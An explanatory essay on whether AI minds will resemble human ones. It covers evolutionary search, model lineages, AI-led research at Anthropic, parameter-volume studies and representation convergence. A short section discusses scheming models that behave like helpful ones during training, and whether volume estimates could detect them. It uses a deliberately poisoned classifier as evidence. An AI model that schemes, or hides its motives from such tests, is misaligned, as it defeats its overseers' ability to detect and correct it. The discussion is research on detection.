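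This makes it risky to infer what minds must be like from the ones evolution has produced. Lehman and Stanley imagine a man alone on an island who has seen only birds fly. He concludes that flight requires feathered wings that flap. When he sees a bat, he learns that feathers aren't necessary, but he still thinks flapping is until he sees a helicopter. Until recently, nearly everything we knew about intelligence came from animals, so we may also be mistaking some features of our own minds for requirements of intelligence.

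Lehman and Stanley also describe *novelty search*, a computer search that doesn't score progress. The program keeps a robot's controller if the robot behaves differently from earlier robots, whether or not it gets closer to its goal. In several experiments, this found ways through mazes, and ways to walk on two legs, more effectively than a search that rewarded success. A robot may have to move away from a maze's exit to get round a wall, and a program that rewards closeness to the exit will discard the robots that do so. The region a search can reach therefore depends on what it keeps as well as on the size of its steps.

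### Strange results from small steps

A search by small steps can still produce designs that look very unfamiliar to us. The computer scientist Pablo Funes designed Lego structures with an evolutionary program that relied on the rules of physics and had no rules about how people normally divide up a building task. In *Surprise in Design*, Funes accepts that the results have an "alien look". Two other researchers, Ronald and Sipper, wrote that they were completely taken aback by the structures, which they thought lacked the familiar appearance that helps people trust ordinary engineered ones.

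Funes thinks the structures look strange because human culture had much less influence on the search. Human engineers try the arrangements that other engineers use, so they rarely try most of the other arrangements that would hold up. Funes found the surprise encouraging, and suggested that people might one day walk over bridges designed this way, just as they now trust aeroplanes that at first glance look unable to fly.

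Arthur and Polak's program behaved similarly. It found non-obvious ways to build even simple circuits, and one of its four-digit adders contained an entire three-digit adder that wasn't connected to anything. Such leftovers usually disappeared later, when the program found a circuit that did the same job with fewer parts.

These judgements are about how structures look and how circuits are wired, so we can't infer from them how strange an evolved mind would be. They do rule out the simple argument that AI will be human-like because developers work by small steps and will therefore end up with something familiar. To end up there, a search has to start near familiar designs or favour them along the way, and even then it may end up far from them.

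### What one AI model inherits from another

Developers often make a new model by *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The new model begins as an exact copy of its parent. But when a company pretrains a new model, it usually starts from random parameters. Its engineers still reuse much of the architecture, training code and data from earlier models, and they may train the new model partly on text generated by older models.

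How similar two models are therefore depends on what we compare, as with other designs. Suppose engineers change ten lines of a 10,000-line training program and run it again from a new random start. The two models may share no parameter values, even though 99.9% of the lines in their training programs are the same. How similarly they behave depends on the training process.

Many developers publish their fine-tuned models on the website Hugging Face and name the model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Five of Granite's 18 children are fine-tuned versions, and the other 13 are compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely. Only two of the 18 have children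 of their own.

Laufer and colleagues treated the short description attached to each model as its DNA. The description lists details such as the model's licence, languages and task. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models picked at random. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random mutation would instead make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child independently changed a fifth of its parent's traits, it would keep 80% of them, but two siblings would share only about 64%, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Siblings can be more alike than that if developers keep making the same changes. For example, a large model may list many languages, and dozens of developers may each release a version for English alone, so that each version differs from the parent in the same way. The listed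 task changed in 23% of the steps from parent to child, and a single ordering of tasks predicted the direction of 95% of those changes.

The descriptions are labels, however, and two models with identical labels may behave quite differently. Some of the likeness between siblings may come from the software that developers use to publish their models. About 30% of the derived models come with longer documentation containing words such as "automatically generated". The trees also leave out models that companies keep private, and each tree begins with a base model that has no recorded parent, even if its makers took most of its design from earlier work. The trees are good evidence that developers modify existing models on a very large scale and tend to modify them in the same directions, but they can't show whether a model's descendants keep its motives.

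Developers can also merge the parameters of two models, but Laufer and colleagues found this much rarer than other ways of making a new model. Most borrowing between lineages probably happens through published ideas, shared code and training data, which these family trees don't record.

### Automated design search

Researchers have also written programs that search for network designs. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, started with networks that had few connections and no units between input and output. Their program altered a network by adding a unit, adding a connection, or changing the rule that a unit applies to its input. It then gave every connection the same weight, tested the network on a task with several values of that weight, and favoured networks that did well without being too complicated.

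One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there. When all connections shared one random weight, the best network the program found scored 515 on average, compared with 7 for a standard hand-designed network. After training tuned each weight separately, the two scored almost the same, 932 and 918. The program had built much of the skill into the wiring, whereas an ordinary design leaves nearly all of it to training. Without training, the skill depended on the connections sharing a weight, and the program's network scored only 57 when each connection had a different random weight.

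This search began with almost nothing, but most automated searches for network designs start with more. Gaier and Ha report that recent search methods use only building blocks that people already know work well, such as the *self-attention* layers in language models, which let a network relate each word to the others around it. Within that restricted set, even a random search can match the best results. People have already done much of the searching by choosing the blocks, so a random draw from what remains is very different from a random draw from all possible networks.

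More recent systems use a language model to propose the changes. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models suggest edits to a computer program and an automatic test scores the result. The system stores promising programs and gives some of them to the language models as starting points for further edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in the same year, applies a similar method to an AI agent that writes code. The agent edits its own code but not the language model it runs on, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. The system archives versions and can return to one that scored lower than the current best, so a temporary drop in score doesn't end a line of descent.

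These systems work in small steps, as Funes's program did, but their changes come from models trained on a great deal of human code, which is a reason to expect more familiar designs. Familiar designs aren't guaranteed, though, because the systems keep whichever edits pass a test, and a design that no person can follow can still pass if the test measures only speed or accuracy.

### Does AI-led research take longer steps?

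AI systems now do much of the work of designing their successors, at least at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

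The first measure uses a scale from 0, where AI has no part in the work, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, AI either led or did large pieces under close human direction. None of the work had reached level 5.

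Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic rated the work by examining internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI risks error.

Even if the 26% is exactly right, it measures who did the work, not how far each new design is from the last. A task led by Claude would count as level 4 whether it changed one setting in an existing training program or produced a new kind of network.

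AI could also speed up the search without lengthening the steps. Suppose a laboratory used to make 10 small changes a month and now makes 40. If all the changes push in the same direction, its designs will move four times as far in a year. If each change goes in a random direction, the designs will move only about twice as far, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of changes.

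There is also some reason to expect longer steps. Engineers reuse old code partly because writing new code is laborious, and that reason weakens when an AI can rewrite a whole system overnight. But they also reuse designs because a large training run is expensive and an untested design may waste it. AIs that do research don't remove that cost, so radical designs will probably appear first in small, cheap experiments. People also still choose the tasks at level 4, and someone who asks for an improvement to the current model will usually get a modified version of it.

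Settling this would require a record of what changed between one model and the next, which companies rarely publish. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that existing evidence is insufficient even to measure how far AI has automated AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the public depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, had special access to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but it could publish only part of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers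 at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently expects rivals to be able to use its methods if they learn of them, so how much developers borrow from one another's AI designs depends partly on how well companies keep their secrets.

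## How training selects one network among many

In a large neural network, a vast number of parameter settings fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. The one a developer gets depends on the training procedure, the random starting values, and how much of the parameter space each behaviour takes up.

### Gradient descent

The usual procedure is *gradient descent*. It lowers the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For each parameter, the computer calculates how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these rates is the *gradient*. The computer then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

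new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that engineers choose to set the length of the step. Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and predicts *w* × *x*. In its only training example, *x* is 2 and the right answer is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 0, the loss is 36 and the gradient is −24. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.2 and the loss falls to about 13. The next step takes *w* to 1.92 and the loss to about 4.7. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

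*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, which is faster than using every example but adds some noise.

Gradient descent searches incrementally, like evolution, but with much better information about where to go. Mutations occur whether or not they help, while the gradient shows which way to change every parameter to reduce the loss. Gradient descent could still get stuck at a *local minimum*, where the loss rises in every direction, much as a population can get stuck on one of Wright's peaks. *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023), a researcher's blog post, says that large networks appear to have almost no local minima. Nearly all the points where the gradient is zero are *saddle points*, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. As in evolution, a search with many possible directions is less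 likely to get stuck.

### Parameter volume

The *parameter volume* of a behaviour is the probability that a network's parameters produce it when they are drawn at random from the distribution engineers use to set starting parameters.

We can calculate every volume exactly for a network with a single unit. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either −1 or +1. It calculates the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and outputs 1 if the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. We draw each of its three parameters, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the bias *b*, uniformly from −1 to 1. The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions.

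Ignoring signs, the size of each of the three parameters is uniform between 0 and 1. If *b* has size *t*, the pairs of weight sizes that add up to less than *t* form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length *t*, which has area *t*²/2. Averaging this area over all values of *t* from 0 to 1 gives a probability of 1/6 that the size of *b* exceeds the other two sizes added together. In these cases the weights are too small to change the output, so the unit always outputs 1 if *b* is positive and always outputs 0 if it is negative. Each of these two functions has a volume of 1/12.

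The same calculation applies to each of the three weights. If *w*₁ is larger than the other two together, the unit copies or reverses *x*₁. If *w*₂ is larger than the other two together, it copies or reverses *x*₂. The three weights together give six functions, each with a volume of 1/12, for a total of 1/2.

In the other half of the cases, no parameter outweighs the other two, so the score takes the sign shared by at least two of its three terms. The signs of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* have eight equally likely combinations, and each gives a different function with a volume of 1/16. If all three are positive, the output is 1 unless both inputs are −1 (OR). If only *b* is negative, the output is 1 only when both inputs are +1 (AND). The other six functions are OR and AND with one or both inputs reversed.

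The two remaining functions are *exclusive-or*, which outputs 1 when the inputs differ, and its opposite. Exclusive-or requires positive scores for both (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). These scores add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. But the scores for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) also add up to 2*b*, and neither may be positive, so *b* cannot be positive. No setting can therefore produce exclusive-or. The same reasoning rules out its opposite, so both functions have a volume of 0.

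Now suppose two training examples require an output of 1 for (+1, +1) and 0 for (−1, −1). Four functions fit: copy *x*₁, copy *x*₂, AND, and OR. Their volumes add to 7/24. If we keep drawing parameters until they fit both examples, we get each copying function with probability (1/12) ÷ (7/24) = 2/7, or about 29%. We get AND and OR with probability 3/14 each, or about 21%. Picking one of the four functions at random would give each a probability of 25%.

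The volumes depend on the distribution we draw from. If we drew *b* from between −2 and 2 instead, the two constant functions would each have a volume of 1/4. But for a real network, we can look up the distribution the engineers used.

### Does training follow volume?

Training might favour a behaviour with a small volume, because gradient descent doesn't draw parameters at random. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, a million times on the same 10,000 images, from different random starting points, and stopped each run when the network got all of them right. They recorded its answers on 100 other images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers, and the network can in principle give any of them while still fitting the training images.

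They compared the results with those from random parameters that fit the training images. Finding such parameters by guesswork would have taken far too long, so they drew another million sets of answers from a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two samples shared 913 sets of answers, which made up 97.7% of the gradient descent sample and 99.96% of the random one. The probabilities of these shared sets usually differed by less than a factor of ten between the two methods, and were many orders of magnitude above the average of 10⁻³⁰. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and the random draws 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because accurate functions have large volumes, and that gradient descent has only a secondary effect.

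The weak point is the approximation, since real networks aren't infinitely wide. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided it by drawing the parameters of a small image-recognition network at random until it classified every training image correctly. It did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the parameter space than those that don't.

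The slide deck *Loss landscape is all you need* compares guesswork with gradient descent on a network with over 10,000 parameters but only 2 to 32 training images, of two kinds. Guesswork can't handle many more images than that. Someone who labels images by tossing a coin gets 16 out of 16 right about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 out of 32 about once in 4 billion. The two methods did equally well only when the networks being compared had a similar loss. Otherwise, gradient descent did much better.

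Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem, which was that Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights give large outputs, so by the time the network gets every training image right, the loss is close to zero, the gradient is tiny, and training nearly stops. Using those starting weights and 16 training images of zeros and sevens, Peleg and Hein got 83.6% accuracy from gradient descent and 82.8% from guessing. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guessing did about as well as before, because scaling a layer's weights up or down doesn't change which digit this kind of network picks.

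They also found that widening the network improved the results of gradient descent but hardly changed those of guessing, so gradient descent itself must contribute to the improvement.

### More data, smaller gap

Tests on larger datasets had given the opposite result. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes work by Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. They found that in many of their models, the most common networks with a low training loss generalised at least as well as those trained by carefully tuned gradient descent.

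Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters and allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Instead of guessing, they ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and avoided levels of accuracy it had already visited often. This let them estimate how many settings lie at each level, even when such settings are extremely rare. For the simplest of their three networks, identifying handwritten digits from 0 to 9, they found:

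| Training images | Accuracy of a typical random setting that fits | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three networks, on both digits and pictures of clothing. But it didn't always shrink steadily. For one network it fell to 8.3 points with 300 images and then rose to 12.6 with 600. A remaining gap of 13.5 points is also large, and 600 images is very little data. Volume explains a good deal of what training finds in these networks, and may explain more as the data grow, but the early claim that gradient descent hardly matters was too strong.

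The answer also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves this for *matrix factorisation*, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. Widening the model makes guessing worse, and provably inferior to gradient descent, while deepening it makes guessing better.

### Why simple functions take up more room

In the single-unit example, the six functions with the largest volume depend on at most one input. AND and OR, which depend on both, have less volume. Larger networks have a similar but much stronger bias towards simple functions, because many different parameter settings produce them. Simple forms are common in biology for roughly the same reason.

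*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of this bias to test whether it is what makes networks generalise. The preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), gives the details. The networks had seven yes-or-no inputs, which can combine in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). The researchers measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. They weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1.

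They then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes. When the function was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random from all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance, as in Belrose and Pope's parody of counting arguments.

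Even under the weaker bias, the simplest functions had about 10²⁵ times the average volume. The bias still failed because there are so many complex functions. Each additional binary digit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the volume of each one, every level of complexity has about the same total volume, and the training data can determine which level fits. If each extra digit instead cuts the volume of a function by only 30%, the total volume grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 per digit. After 50 digits, the complex functions together have about 20 million times the volume of the simple ones. According to Mingard and colleagues, the bias in ordinary networks exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions.

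*Neural Redshift* (2024) also traces the bias toward simple functions to the network's design. Chiang and colleagues' result held with a different loss function but disappeared in a network designed not to have this bias.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a related result about large networks whose parameters we draw at random from those that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* could explain the data, and we draw a large one of width *W* and depth *D*. With *n* training examples, the large network will, with high probability, get at most about *wdWD*/*n* of new cases wrong, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the small network is 5 units wide and 2 layers deep, and the large one is 100 wide and 10 deep, this comes to 10,000/*n*, or 1% with a million examples, though the constants and logarithms could make the true bound much larger.

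The proof resembles the earlier argument about free bits. A large network can contain a small one in a huge number of ways, because many of the large network's other parameters hardly affect the output. Madhow and Wang's result holds even if some of the training answers are corrupted, but it doesn't apply to networks trained by gradient descent, and nobody could carry out the random draw in practice.

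### The chance of drawing a trained language model

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. Starting from its trained parameters, they measured how far they could move in many random directions before the model's predictions changed by more than a small fixed amount. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region, meaning the probability that a random draw from the starting distribution would land in it. The probability was about 1 in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ (a 1 followed by 360 million zeros). They compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row.

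The true probability is likely higher, because the region may stretch a long way in a few directions that a random sample will miss, just as someone who measures a needle in random directions will mostly measure its thickness. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by favouring directions in which the loss changes slowly, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

The estimate also covers only the region around one setting, and other regions can behave in exactly the same way. If a layer has 1,000 units, we can rearrange them in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways without changing what the network does, provided each unit keeps its connections. The local volume is therefore smaller than the total volume of settings that produce the behaviour, though this is a tiny correction to a number with 360 million zeros.

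Training routinely reaches such rare settings, so volume can help predict the outcome only when we compare settings that already fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose made this comparison with an image classifier of 3.4 million parameters. They trained an ordinary version and, following Goldstein and colleagues, a "poisoned" version that they rewarded for failing on other images. The poisoned version generalised worse and had a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

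They don't think real training selects fitting settings exactly in proportion to their probability under the starting distribution. They prefer a weaker version, in which the proportionality holds between whole regions of low loss but not within each region. They say more research is needed to confirm or refute any particular version.

### When the route matters

Training is *path-dependent* if its result changes with the starting point or with the order of the training data. Suppose a network predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and the right answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at (0, 0), they end at (1, 1), but if they start at (1, −1), they end at (2, 0). Both networks fit the example, but for the new input (1, 0), the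 first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.

We can see the effect of order by adding a second example, with inputs (1, 0) and the right answer 2, and starting from weights (0, 0). If we train on the original example until it fits and then on the new one, the weights go to (1, 1) and then to (2, 1). The network now gives 3 for the original example instead of 2, so the second stage of training has partly undone the first. If we train on the new example first, the weights go straight to (2, 0), which fits both. If we keep alternating between the examples, we approach (2, 0) whichever comes first, so the order makes more difference when training happens in separate stages.

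The size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. In Mingard and colleagues' work on digits, a few tens of the 10³⁰ possible sets of answers accounted for 90% of the probability, so a million starting points led mostly to the same few results. In the experiment with seven inputs, where the networks had only 64 training examples, 1,000 starting points led to many different functions. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing only the scale of the starting weights made a large difference.

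Fort and Jastrzebski, in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that the learning rate, the width of the network and a penalty on large weights also influence the path that training takes. They also found regions of low loss that connect sets of solutions, rather like the neutral sets of RNA. Two runs that end far apart may therefore have reached different parts of one connected region.

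These experiments give little direct evidence about large language models. Repeating a training run thousands of times is feasible for a network that classifies digits, but far too expensive for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Scherlis and Belrose measured Pythia's volume at several points during training and found that it fell as the model learned. They didn't compare models with different starting points, but they suggest estimating how many starting points lead to a given behaviour, which would show how often training produces it.

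Large language models are trained in stages, and the order of pretraining and reinforcement learning clearly matters, because reinforcement learning can reward only behaviour that the model already produces some of the time. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the right answer to a question is ten tokens long. A model that picked tokens at random would give this answer about once in 10⁴⁷ tries, so it would practically never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model might get it right once in a hundred tries. Reinforcement learning can then make the answer more common, but its search begins from whatever pretraining produced. As in the example with two weights, a later stage may also undo part of what an earlier one taught.

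### Behaviour on data and motives

These studies measure the volumes of behaviours on particular data. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on the training images and the 100 test images, even if their answers differed on other images. In the single-unit example, AND and copying *x*₁ differ only on the input (+1, −1). If we never tested that input, we would record them as one behaviour with a volume of 1/12 + 1/16 = 7/48, and we couldn't tell how much of it came from each.

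The same problem would arise with motives. A model that wants to help its users and a schemer could give identical answers throughout training and testing. We would add their volumes, and we couldn't learn from the total which kind of model training is more likely to produce. To separate them, we would need a situation in which they act differently. Most of the networks in these experiments also have no motives to compare, because they only classify images or reproduce simple functions.

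We also can't use the bias towards simple functions to predict a network's motives without knowing which motives are simple for that network to represent, and none of these studies measured that.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates of volume might eventually help to detect scheming. Their poisoned classifier is somewhat encouraging, because it had a smaller volume than the ordinary version even when they measured volume on training images that both versions classified equally well. But a developer who suspects a model of scheming might not have an ordinary version to compare it with. The comparison would also have misled Scherlis and Belrose for much of the earlier training, when the poisoned network had the larger volume.

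## Whether separate searches arrive at similar minds

Searches *converge* when they separately arrive at similar results. If very different searches kept producing similar minds, we could expect AIs to be somewhat like us even if developers started far from human designs. But searches can converge for reasons that wouldn't apply to a new search, so we also need to know why they converged.

Two searches can arrive at similar minds because they have the same task, because they start from the same material, or because the same constraints leave few designs that work. Similarly, two pupils may give the same answer to a sum because they both worked it out correctly, because they copied it from the same book, or because the question offered only two answers.

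Shared mistakes help tell these causes apart. If both pupils write that 17 × 6 is 112, they probably copied, since nothing in the calculation leads to 112. We can also change one cause at a time and see whether the similarity remains.

### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution depends so heavily on accidents that replaying the history of life would produce a completely different set of living things, with different minds. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, has argued that evolution would reach many of the same results again, including something like human intelligence, because unrelated lineages have so often evolved the same features.

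We can compare animal lineages that separated long ago, though we can't rerun their history as Lenski did with the bacteria that evolved the ability to use citrate. *Evolution of brains and computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) gives the example of the camera eye, which evolved independently in vertebrates, in cephalopods such as squid and octopuses, and in some jellyfish, all under the same laws of optics.

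Minds seem to converge too, at least roughly. Solé and Seoane date the split between the brains of birds and mammals to 340 million years ago. The two have obviously different structures, yet both support learning by association, avoiding predators and making decisions. The octopus lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and an octopus has eight extra clusters of neurons that control its arms somewhat independently. People often call octopuses alien, but they perform tasks much like those of other animals. Solé and Seoane cite octopuses and magpies as animals whose minds share complexities with human behaviour despite very different brains.

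A shared ability to learn by association is a coarse kind of likeness. Such learning may occur in organisms without neurons, in which case finding it in both octopuses and people tells us little about how alike their minds are. The last common ancestor of octopuses, crows and people probably already had neurons, so the searches that led to their minds were not fully separate.

More specific abilities show a different pattern. Songbirds and dolphins imitate a great deal. Non-human primates are rather poor at it, even though the chimpanzee lineage split from ours only six or seven million years ago. So imitation seems to have evolved more than once, and a species' close relatives can lack an ability that its distant relatives have. Other animals have at most a limited capacity to remember personal episodes and plan for the future. No other species appears to have a language with recursion,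 which lets us put one clause inside another without limit.

We can't infer much from the fact that language of this kind has appeared only once. Only a species with language can ask how often language evolves, so it will always find at least one case, its own, however unlikely language was to evolve. The animal evidence supports Conway Morris on broad abilities, but Gould could still be right about the abilities that make human minds distinctive.

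### What brains and computers have in common

Computers didn't evolve, so they are a useful comparison with brains, but engineers can copy from brains. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They modelled it on real neurons, and the units in today's networks descend from it, so this likeness was copied. But Solé and Seoane point out that the genes in a cell also regulate one another through threshold-like responses, which nobody designed to resemble neurons. Thresholds may therefore be widely useful as well as copied.

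Vision is a better test, because engineers copied the layered arrangement of the visual system but training largely determined what each layer would do. Neurons early in the visual system respond to edges and to bars of light at particular angles, and later regions combine these into shapes. In networks trained to recognise objects, researchers have found units whose activity correlates with that of neurons in people doing the same task. Natural images also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on copying. A statistical analysis by Stephens and colleagues found that edges are the simplest and most salient features of these images, so detecting edges is useful to any system that has to make sense of them.

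Wiring gives an example of a shared constraint. Take a block of *N* units in a circuit and count the connections, *C*, between the block and everything outside it. In both brains and computer chips, the count roughly follows Rent's rule:

*C* = *k* × *N*ᵖ

Here *k* is the average number of connections per unit, and *p* is about 0.8 in both cases. A block ten times as large therefore has only about 6.3 (10⁰·⁸) times as many outside connections. The human cortex and the nervous system of a tiny worm both fit this pattern. Brains and chips have to pack many connections into a small space, which favours keeping most of them short. But the rule describes how much wiring a circuit has, not what it computes, so the worm can satisfy it even though it doesn't think anything like a person.

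In a 2022 table, Solé and Seoane also listed deep neural networks as having no language and no ability to generalise, and they argued that making the networks larger would not be enough. They suggested that letting artificial agents evolve might be an easier route to human-like language, and described experiments in which robots developed a grammar by talking to one another about objects around them. Language models have since become fluent by predicting text that people had already written. So a search can arrive at a human ability without repeating the history that produced it in humans, although in this case the models learned from the products of that history.

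### A map with empty regions

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) place living things and machines on three maps. They define cognition broadly, as the capacity to sense, process and act on information, so they can include single cells as well as people.

| Space | Axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly systems without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, clumps of cells grown in a laboratory |
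| Animals with neurons, and artificial agents | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Honeybee colonies, humans, robot swarms |
| Pairs of humans and AIs | Complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | A person with a simple chatbot, a companion robot or a language model |

(The caption to their diagram of the third space lists the complexity of the human's thinking in place of human control.)

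In all three spaces, known systems form clusters with large gaps between them. In the second, artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and *agency* is low. By agency, Solé and colleagues mean how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence. They write this as

agency = |∂*J*/∂π|

where π is the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and *J* is how far it can expect to stay from breakdown or death over some period if it follows that policy. Suppose a rabbit has a 90% chance of surviving the week if it reacts well to foxes and a 20% chance if it reacts badly. Its choices matter a great deal. A chess program is still on the disk whether it wins or loses, so its agency is zero. People can also copy, pause or reset it, and they choose its objective.

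This may understate the agency of recent AI models, because developers build on models that behave well and withdraw others. But a model can survive this selection without having to find food or escape predators.

Solé and colleagues give several reasons for the gaps. Evolution reaches only a few of the workable designs, and which ones it reaches depends on its history, the energy a design uses and the needs of each environment. Engineers mostly build with familiar materials and methods. Some combinations may be physically unstable, and some of the axes aren't independent, so a change along one brings a change along another.

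A region can be empty even if it could be filled. In the space of human–AI pairs, the region with complex AIs and rich conversation stayed mostly empty until language models arrived. A decade earlier, someone looking at that space might have concluded that only humans could hold such conversations.

The maps also don't show how large the gaps are, because Solé and colleagues placed the systems by judgement, relative to one another, on axes without units. Different axes would produce different clusters. On the agency axis, a language model is further from us than a bee is. If we added an axis for command of human language, the model would be very close to us on it and the bee far away.

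### Do networks form the same picture of the world?

Neural networks allow more exact comparisons, because researchers can read every number inside them. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input, and treats two inputs as similar if their lists are similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the hypothesis compares images and sentences to those shadows.

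The numbers inside a vision model can't be compared directly with those inside a language model, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each model treated as similar. They used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model treated as most similar, and the ten other captions that the language model treated as most similar to that image's caption. They then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared on both lists. If three of the ten matched, the image's score was 0.3.

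Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest average was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated lists would share about 0.1 neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of this convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, as the experiments on parameter volume found, and this further narrows the range of representations they are likely to learn.

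Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why networks trained on pictures and networks trained on words might learn similar representations. Suppose umbrellas appear in 1% of scenes, puddles in 1%, and both together in 0.5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes, so they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts. Huh and colleagues show that some common training methods make the similarity between a network's representations of two things match the logarithm of this ratio, apart from a constant. If each thing in the world has exactly one picture and one word, the ratio is 50 in both pictures and words, and a network trained on either will learn the same similarity.

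Real language doesn't meet that condition. Suppose that writers who mention an umbrella leave out the puddle half the time because it seems obvious. Umbrellas and puddles now appear together in 0.25% of descriptions, and puddles in 0.75%, so the ratio falls to 0.0025 ÷ (0.01 × 0.0075), or about 33. The network trained on text has learned about what people choose to mention as well as about rain. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof holds only for the ideal case, and that images and text may each contain information the other lacks.

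### Agreement on categories, disagreement on details

Three papers published in 2026 tested the hypothesis more strictly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noticed that large models can look similar by chance. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks will usually get a higher best score by chance alone. Wider layers also inflate some measures of similarity.

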